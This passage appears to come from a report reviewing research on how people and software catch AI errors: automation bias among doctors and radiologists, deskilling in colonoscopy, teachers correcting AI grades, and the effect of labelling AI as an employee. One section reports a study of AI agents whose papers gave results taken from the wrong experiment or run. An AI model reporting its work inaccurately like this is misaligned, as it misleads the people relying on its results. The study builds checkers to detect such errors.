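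The results also help to explain why users find errors hard to predict. When one of the top 12 models made a mistake in a group of four variants, it usually got only one wrong, so a user who had watched it handle the other three would have had little warning. The tasks people found difficult were also a poor guide to where models would fail, as the uneven frontier would suggest. The human testers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found counting objects and reading text in images among the easiest tasks, though these were among the hardest for the models. Users also can't rely on a model to sound unsure when it is wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases Kelly and colleagues examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't measure how often the models hedged when they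 were right, so a hedge may not be much of a warning either.

These figures don't measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. That makes the test harder for models than a random set of easy questions. Individual human testers were right 91% of the time on the version of each question they were given.

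### Numbers that are real but in the wrong place

Some organisations would rather have software do the checking. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works on scientific papers written by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to 15 published papers. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Commentators tend to call such failures fabrication.

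A software check that flagged any number in a paper that didn't appear in the agent's files would catch invented numbers, but it would have missed most of the unsupported results in the papers the researchers examined. To test the idea, they labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that weren't results. Of the remaining 211, 53 lacked proper support, but 47 of those 53 did appear in the agent's files, where they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the overhead of a quantum operation, when the 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds. Another credited the new method with a score that belonged to the method it was supposed to beat.

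The simple search passed 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. A person who looks up a number and finds it in the results may make the same mistake. They suspected an error and checked for it but didn't recognise it, and they may now trust the number more.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also checks what a number refers to. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels beside matching values in the files. For instance, one sentence gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and a results file contained 0.87487 under a label with the same words. To guard against coincidental matches, the checker repeats the comparison with ten slightly different values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. It certifies the original number only if that number scores well and beats all ten. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but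 the checker didn't certify it because the best match was a configuration setting.

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 had proper support. However, it certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper, and most of the uncertified numbers also had support (57% and 72% in the two samples). A manager who treated every uncertified number as wrong would discard a lot of good work, so the researchers recommend sending these numbers to a person.

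The researchers also gave the same evidence to an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers, far more than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that came from the wrong place. The checker and the model worked best together. Of 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those had support.

Spot checks of the main figures can also mislead. The AI judge looked at only a few numbers in each paper and rated an agent running on Opus 5.5 almost as highly as an OpenAI agent. The checker could certify only 14% of the Opus agent's numbers, compared with 63% of the OpenAI agent's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the Opus agent reports its headline results correctly and is less careful elsewhere, but they treat this as a hypothesis because they haven't hand-labelled enough of its numbers.

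The study covers one benchmark, and two of its authors labelled the numbers. The checker checks only where a number came from. It could pass the 22% figure for failed runs in GPT-6 Astra's pilot because the figure came from the experiment described, even though GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted it.

### Developers who felt faster

Users' impressions are easy to collect, and many organisations rely on them to decide whether a tool works. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested one such impression in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each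 one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

The developers were experts working on code they knew well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Still, they were wrong about whether the AI sped them up or slowed them down, possibly because work feels quicker when it takes less effort. The trial measured speed, not errors, so it doesn't show that developers misjudge how often AI code is wrong. Error rates would probably be harder to judge than speed, though, because a developer can check the time but can't count errors that nobody notices.

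The slowdown finding is out of date. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. With AI, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these figures unreliable and likely to understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and these may well have been the tasks where it helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

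So a developer who says today that AI saves time may well be right. But the developers in the first trial said the same when AI was slowing them down, so their employer couldn't have learned from their answers whether AI was saving them time.

### Choosing between the four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Which models are generally capable, and in which fields | Very low for the organisation | Its own tasks and standards, and often consistency |
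| Hand-graded samples of its own work | How the tool falls short of its standards, and roughly how often | Hours of skilled work, repeated when the model changes | Rare errors, and errors the graders can't recognise |
| Automated checks | Errors of one defined kind, across all outputs | Work to build and test, then little per output | Any error the rule doesn't describe |
| Users' impressions | Problems that nobody thought to test for | Very low | How often errors occur, and errors nobody noticed |

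Users' impressions are poor evidence of how often a tool fails, but they can suggest what to check. Suppose a claims handler complains that an insurer's summarising tool muddles amended policies. The complaint might come from one memorable bad summary. To find out, a manager can have an experienced handler grade a sample of summaries of amended policies against the files. If many are wrong because the tool uses the original policy instead of the latest one, the insurer can add an automated check that compares policy dates on every claim. That check will miss any summary that uses the right policy but misstates what it covers, so the insurer still needs to grade some by hand.

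Grading takes much less time if staff already know what the right answer looks like than if they have to redo the analysis to find out, as they would with the Kleding memos. Hong and colleagues also say that their method is more work than most standard benchmarks. This extra work is a reason to ask how many outputs a sample needs.

### How many outputs to check

Imagine that a handler has checked 30 summaries and found no errors. It would be natural to conclude that the tool is reliable. But if the tool gets a share p of its summaries wrong, and each error is independent of the others, the chance of finding none in n summaries is

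(1 − p)ⁿ

A tool with a 10% error rate would have a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of producing 30 clean summaries. The handler can therefore rule out an error rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence (the exact limit is 9.5%). But a tool with a 5% error rate would have a 21% chance of producing 30 clean summaries, so the handler can't rule that rate out.

To rule out a given error rate, the handler needs enough clean outputs to bring that chance down to 5%:

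| Error rate to rule out | Outputs to check, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a quick approximation of the number of checks needed. At 15 minutes each, 299 checks take about 75 hours, and the supplier may since have replaced the version of the tool that the handler checked. If the handler finds a single error, the number needed to rule out a 1% error rate rises to 473.

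The table's figures also apply only if the handler recognises every error. A handler who recognises only 70% of them, like the staff in the thousand-output example, needs 427 clean checks to rule out an error rate of 1%. For this handler, 30 clean summaries rule out only rates above about 14%.

A large sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong tasks. People often try a new tool on simple work first, partly because they can check the answers quickly. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 claims are simple and 200 are complicated, and that the tool gets one in 1,000 simple claims and one in five complicated claims wrong. Its overall error rate is about 4%, and nearly all the errors are in the complicated claims. A manager who checks 299 simple claims has a 74% chance of finding no errors, and may then announce that the error rate is below 1%. That is true of simple claims, but the manager has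 learned nothing about the complicated ones.

A random sample of 299 claims from the whole set would include about 60 complicated ones and about 12 errors. The manager could discover the problem with even less work by checking 30 complicated claims. On average, six of them would be wrong, and the chance of finding no errors would be about 1 in 800.

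## Doctors trained in AI who still followed wrong advice

Once an organisation has found out where its AI tool makes errors, it has to tell the people who use it. It usually does this through training, which the EU's AI Act also relies on. The training is often more general, and teaches staff how AI systems work, why they make mistakes and how to question an answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training would still follow wrong advice.

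### Wrong advice in three cases out of six

The 44 doctors came from several medical institutions in Pakistan. Their course had covered what large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (using GPT-4o) and ordinary medical references, but didn't have to. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the recommendations unchanged and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

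Three doctors who didn't know which advice each participant had received then marked the answers. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. A second measure was whether the participant's first-choice diagnosis was right.

| Measure | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
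|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained wrong advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors who received the errors got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62% of the flawed cases. However, NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors couldn't have misled the rest, so the doctors who did consult it probably did worse than 62%.

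Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it could only compare wrong advice with correct advice. A doctor who recognised a wrong recommendation and diagnosed the case alone would still have lacked the correct advice that the other group received. The consultants' experiment did include an unaided group, so it is better evidence that wrong advice leaves people worse off than no advice.

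The errors were also far more common than the doctors had reason to expect, because they had learned about the real ChatGPT and the researchers then altered half of its answers. A doctor whose trust matched ChatGPT's usual accuracy would have trusted these recommendations too much. The trial is therefore a hard test of whether doctors can spot individual errors, but a poor guide to how often they would follow a wrong recommendation in ordinary practice.

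All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show what the course achieved. If untrained doctors would have scored 28 points lower with the wrong advice, the course halved the damage. If they would have scored 14 points lower, it did nothing, and if they would have scored 8 points lower, it made matters worse. The trial does show that wrong advice still had a large effect on doctors after 20 hours of training, so an employer can't treat a certificate of attendance as proof that staff will catch errors.

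*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with a similar design, suggests what the training may have lacked. All 72 doctors had AI training, but half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for the case at hand beside the recommendations. The rating was averaged from three AI models and shown with a traffic-light colour. The doctors who saw both scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All the doctors had learned in training that ChatGPT could be wrong, but only the ratings gave them a reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. The trial can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the benchmark figure.

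### Comparing people with and without training

To measure the effect of training, researchers have to give it to some people and not others, ideally at random. The consulting experiment did this with its half-hour prompting overview, which didn't help on the misleading case. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, although the researchers could not assign pupils at random.

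The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then practised in small groups. They received a task and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they worked through six science problems with a chatbot, alongside pupils who had not attended. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out important information.

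| What pupils did | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The first and last rows together show that workshop pupils replaced an incomplete prompt or followed it up about 79% of the time, compared with about 52% for the other pupils. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final scores. They had practised on other subjects, so they must have applied something they learned there to the science problems.

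It is less clear that the workshop taught pupils to pick out the bad prompts. Those who attended also accepted slightly fewer of the good ones, and the workshop's effects on the two kinds of prompt did not differ significantly. Pupils who had become more doubtful of everything would show much the same pattern. Their better judgement of answers is stronger evidence that they could tell good from bad, but Clerc and colleagues measured it only where pupils had accepted the suggested prompt, and the two groups had accepted different prompts.

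Which classes attended depended on school timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils took the test after only two days, and it didn't involve checking facts against outside sources, which is what a claims handler or a paralegal most needs to do. Clerc and colleagues note that controlled evidence on short courses in schools is still limited, and that existing studies are often small or have no comparison group.

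A higher score on an AI literacy questionnaire after such a course is weak evidence that staff will check AI's answers more carefully. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) used a questionnaire to evaluate a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. The 141 people who took the tutorial reported higher AI literacy than 133 people in a control group, with average scores of 55.2 and 51.4. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because the control group's material also discussed AI's limits. Neither result shows how many errors people would catch. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did.

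General courses leave users to work out for themselves where a particular tool fails. An alternative is to teach them that tool's weak points. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examined why earlier attempts to do this had not fully succeeded. In those attempts, researchers used software to group a model's answers, find the groups with many errors and describe what the questions in those groups had in common. They then taught users the descriptions.

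Stringham and colleagues found teachable patterns in models' errors, which counts against one possible explanation, that there was no pattern worth teaching. They grouped the questions in two datasets by their existing labels, and some groups were both large and full of errors. They conclude that this kind of teaching could work, but needs better software for finding the patterns and a better way to measure success. They propose testing whether users can apply the patterns to predict where the model is likely to go wrong.

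An insurer could run such a test at little cost. After teaching claims handlers that its tool makes mistakes on amended policies, it could show them 20 claims and ask which summaries they would check first. If they pick the right ones but still let errors through, they are either not checking the summaries or not recognising the errors, and more training on the tool's weak points won't fix that.

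Practice with feedback can teach the same thing, as it slowly did in the Marvin game, but only if the tool makes some errors during the practice. A new employee who sees only right answers in the first week with a tool learns to trust it.

Teaching people a tool's specific errors should help in theory, because it tells them which outputs to doubt. But the evidence that it works is no stronger than the evidence for general courses, and a supplier's update can make the lesson wrong. A general course stays useful for longer and may well get people to ask more questions. Teaching specific errors is probably still worth the extra work for a tool that many people use for the same task.

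### Losing the skill to recognise errors

Training can give people a reason to check AI output, but they need skill at the task itself to recognise an error and correct it. People who leave the task to AI may lose some of that skill. For example, reviewers who recognise 80% of the errors in the work they check, and correct 80% of the ones they recognise, fix 64% of those errors. If both rates fall to 70%, they fix only 49%, even if they know as much about the tool as before.

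Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this kind of loss at four centres in Poland. Endoscopists there use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Under the rules of a trial already in progress, the system was on or off depending on the date. The researchers could therefore compare endoscopists' work before AI arrived with their later work on days when it was off.

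In the three months before, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the earlier rate had held, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. All 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

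The main difficulty is that the researchers compared two periods, and more than the use of AI changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may look less carefully, and patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Detection rates also fell furthest at centres where they had started high, perhaps partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

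Even on days when the AI was on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. A review of 20 randomised trials had put the benefit of such systems at about 8 percentage points. The endoscopists may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit because exposure to AI had already weakened the participating endoscopists' unaided work. But a change in the patients or the workload would also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI, and the shortfall on AI days was small enough to be due to chance.

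A commentary published with the study called it the "first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, was more cautious, saying in Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

Mori also worked on one of those studies, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

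| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group did better with AI. After AI was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had it. The inexperienced group's final figure was slightly higher, but the gap mostly disappears after adjusting for differences between the patients.

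This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall in detection rate from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI hadn't raised their detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much. Among the inexperienced endoscopists, two years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

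The two studies also asked different questions, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade once the AI has gone. That would be of little help to most employers, who have no plans to take their tools away. Like the Polish endoscopists, their staff still use AI but have to work without it when it is down or doesn't cover a case.

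The effect may also depend on when people start using AI. In a retrospective study of only six endoscopists, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that those who had trained with AI later performed better (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*).

None of these studies measured whether endoscopists notice growths that the AI misses. Endoscopists who find fewer adenomas unaided will probably also miss more of those that the AI misses, but this is an inference. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment that indirectly supports it, in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on.

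### More cancers found with fewer readings

Fears about lost skill should be weighed against the benefits of a good tool. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with almost 106,000 women that compared this practice with a procedure in which AI decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

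| AI's risk score | Radiologists who read the mammogram | AI marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (low) | One | No |
| 8 or 9 (intermediate) | One | Yes |
| 10 (high) | Two | Yes |

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the mammogram. The system also flagged the mammograms with the highest scores. Radiologists were to recall the women whose mammograms were flagged for further tests, unless the flag was an obvious false alarm.

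About 7% of mammograms in the AI group scored 10, so only one radiologist read each of most of the others. The AI group had 44% fewer readings than the other group (61,248 compared with 109,692). Even so, radiologists found more cancers in the AI group (338 compared with 262), with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765).

The full results came in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group.

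ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly passed. There is also a gap between the 76 extra cancers found and the 11 fewer that appeared later. Some of the extra ones might have taken more than two years to show themselves, and others might never have caused harm.

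The trial tested the whole procedure, so we can't infer from its success how alert the individual radiologists were. There is some evidence that they didn't simply obey the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose mammograms it had flagged as extra high risk, and so overruled it in about 400 cases.

Noticing a cancer that the AI has scored as low risk is different from overruling a warning, and here the procedure gave radiologists less reason to be suspicious. Hernström and colleagues explain that they showed the risk scores to make radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and less likely to overlook cancers in women with high ones. This works for the same reason as directing the checks in the thousand-output example, as long as the scores are good. When a woman with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads her scan, with no marks from the AI and a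 reassuring score. The published totals don't show how many of the 82 interval cancers fell into this group, or how often a radiologist caught a low-scored cancer that would otherwise have become one.

In a laboratory experiment, radiologists often followed wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

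The two results are compatible. Suppose a radiologist rates 70% of mammograms correctly alone, 80% when the AI's suggestion is right and only 20% when it is wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the radiologist will rate 77% correctly with its help, despite catching few of its errors. The radiologist would do better alone only if the AI's accuracy fell below about 83%. A hospital that knew only the radiologist's overall results would see an improvement and might credit the radiologist's vigilance for it, until the AI got worse and the results fell.

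The Polish study raises another doubt about the Swedish comparison. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. If working with AI makes people less careful when they work without it, the readings without AI may have been worse than in a hospital with no AI, and the trial would overstate the benefit. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the trial can't rule it out because it had no group of radiologists who never used AI. It also can't show what happens to radiologists who learn the job with AI from the start, because all but two of the 16 had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms.

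## Whether people correct an error they believe an AI made

A reviewer who recognises an error may still not correct it. A claims handler who sees an odd excess in an AI summary might assume that the tool used a newer policy, or decide that the team that bought the tool should fix the problem. The doctors who followed ChatGPT's wrong advice may not have known it was wrong, so their results are weak evidence of whether people correct errors they notice. To study that, researchers need errors that take little skill or effort to spot.

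### Teachers and an unfair grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would correct a wrong grade. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, a list that marked each of its five answers right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was either too harsh, because four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, or too lenient, because only one was right and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had proposed the grade, and told the rest that an AI grading system had. They then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

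| Proposed grade | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Effect of the AI label after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 further (0.10 to 0.50 further) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | 0.11 closer (0.63 closer to 0.41 further) |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the effect is 0.30 points, or 22% of the average distance under the colleague label. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* gives this percentage in its account of the study. Without the adjustment, the effect is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

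The harsh grade was 5, which was 3 points below the fair grade of 8. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or raised it to 8, the averages would mean that 46% kept the harsh grade when it was attributed to a colleague and 53% kept it when it was attributed to the AI. Teachers gave other grades too, but these percentages suggest that the AI label was a small part of the problem, because much of the error remained under either label.

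Teachers left even more of the error uncorrected when the grade was too lenient, perhaps because few of them wanted to give a pupil 2 out of 10. The AI label made no clear difference to these corrections, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

Because the list already marked the answers, teachers only had to count the right ones. The AI label must therefore have made them either less willing to change the grade or less inclined to count. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so it doesn't quite isolate the correcting step. It also can't show whether teachers can tell good AI grades from bad ones, because every proposed grade was wrong. The same researchers have registered a further experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*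 (2025), to test whether explanations and other cues help teachers tell them apart.

Monash Business School reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. In the paper, the AI label added 0.46 points to the distance for teachers under 51, 0.44 for those with postgraduate degrees, 0.49 for the technologically confident and 0.53 for humanities teachers. The effect was small, and could have been due to chance, among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident with technology, and those who taught science or mathematics. But some of the differences between groups are uncertain. The figures also show how much the label changed each group's grades, not which group left the largest errors, so a young teacher could be more sensitive to the label than an older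 one and still grade more fairly.

### The authors' explanation

After grading, the teachers rated the supposed grader on five qualities. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers tested each one separately. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that when the AI is strict, "people read that as competence".

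This explanation requires the AI label to raise teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, but the paper reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. The gap was smaller when the grade was harsh, which may be what the researchers have in mind. Even so, if teachers deferred to ability, they should have deferred less to the AI. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have adjusted the ratings to fit it. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

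An AI label doesn't always make people more accepting. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* reports that students rated exam questions as slightly less relevant and less well worded when the label named ChatGPT as the author. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

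### Managers with an "AI employee"

Some companies go beyond labelling work as AI-generated and present the AI itself as a member of staff. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), from Boston University and BCG, studied this practice with a survey and an experiment.

Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers in the survey, 31% said their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. These figures measure how common the practice is among managers like these, but not how it affects anyone's work.

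About a week later, the researchers invited the same managers back for an experiment, and 813 of them were included in the analysis. The managers had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five job descriptions or budget reports. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they told managers about who had drafted them. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, some that the drafter was "ALEX-3", an AI employee reporting to them, and some that it was a human employee called Alex.

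Across all the managers, the story made no detectable difference to the errors found, the responsibility felt or any other main outcome. The differences appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

| Managers at organisations with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | "AI employee" (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Share of flagged items that were real errors | 70% | 62% |
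| Asked for another reviewer when a wrong request had a cost | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The paper's main figure, a 16% fall in review accuracy, is for a score that combines the first two rows. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% fall in errors identified and doesn't mention that the effect was limited to these managers. A summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues for the BCG Henderson Institute also lists weaker professional identity and trust among the experiment's findings, but the working paper's evidence on both consists of correlations from the survey.

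There are reasons to be cautious even about the narrower result. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at such organisations, the subgroup had about 190 people, divided among three versions. The researchers couldn't randomly assign managers to organisations, and organisations with AI on their charts tended to be larger and to have more junior managers in the sample. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or daily AI use could produce the same pattern, and none did. The wording also differed in more than the label. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, while the managers in the tool group had only recently started using their tool, so some may have thought ALEX-3 had already proved reliable. The figures come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026, and HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the paper came out in July with a slightly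 different title.

Managers whose organisation charts include AI were more likely than other managers to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% compared with 59%), but any extra review wasn't enough to prevent the effect of the label.

The extra requests for review were usually the right choice under the experiment's rules, though they could also be a way of passing on the work. Managers gained from requesting a review if they had found fewer than half the errors and lost if they had found more, and the average manager in this subgroup found far fewer than half. Requests also matched performance better under the "AI employee" label. In a real organisation, the benefit depends on whether the second reviewer looks more carefully than the first, which the experiment didn't test.

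In The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work*, Wiles suggests that managers feel responsible for mistakes made by their human staff or their tools, but not for those made by an AI employee. One manager interviewed for the study said of an AI's mistakes, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". The Star presents Wiles's explanation as speculation, and the experiment only partly supports it. The managers assigned responsibility after finishing their reviews, so those who knew they had found little may have disclaimed responsibility for the documents afterwards. The evidence that the label shifted responsibility more at these organisations than elsewhere is also fairly weak, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10.

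### Making people accountable for checking

If people check less when they feel less responsible, an employer could try to make them feel more responsible. Le and Kunz examined this in *When humans stop thinking*, which reports six experiments with 1,370 participants. They define "AI complacency" as an employee's tendency to intentionally neglect checking AI output, even when it contains errors. They distinguish it from over-reliance, which they define more narrowly than usual, as deferring to an AI because one believes it has more expertise. A complacent employee may know that the output could be wrong but spends the time on something else.

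In the first experiment, participants imagined working for a marketing agency and decided whether to accept four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. Two of the posts contradicted the client's instructions, including one that advertised the shop as open around the clock. The researchers told some participants to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told the others that a basic check was enough and no manager would look.

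In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent. In the first experiment, a one-point rise in complacency was associated with about 75% higher odds of accepting the post with the wrong opening hours. Complacency was not significantly associated with accepting the two correct posts.

The claim that low accountability causes complacency is less secure than the random assignment suggests, because the main analyses use participants' ratings of how accountable they felt, and people who feel accountable may simply be more careful. In the one experiment that recruited people from the industry in the scenario, 160 retail employees judged an AI summary that wrongly reported praise for a brand's colour options. Those who felt less accountable were more complacent, and more complacent employees were more likely to accept the summary. But apart from this link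 through complacency, employees who felt less accountable were slightly less likely to accept it. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so it isn't clear that feeling less accountable went with accepting the error more often overall. Participants' choices also don't show whether they skipped the check on purpose or misread the details.

In a scenario about a refund, low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when the task was complicated and the workload heavy. This fits the model by Huang and colleagues, in which workers check less because checking takes effort. In a scenario about a warranty claim, complacent participants were more inclined to trust wrong output only if the researchers had told them that their employer would judge them on following procedure. Complacency made no clear difference among those who expected the employer to judge them on results. This scenario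 is the only experimental basis for Le and Kunz's recommendation to hold staff accountable for outcomes. They also recommend automating unnecessary steps to free up employees' attention, which none of the experiments tested.

### Trust in the company's own tool

Employees may also trust a tool because their employer chose it. Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees as it introduced an AI search tool for questions on topics such as leave and benefits. They conclude that some employees trusted the tool's answers because these came through an approved company platform, rather than because they had checked them.

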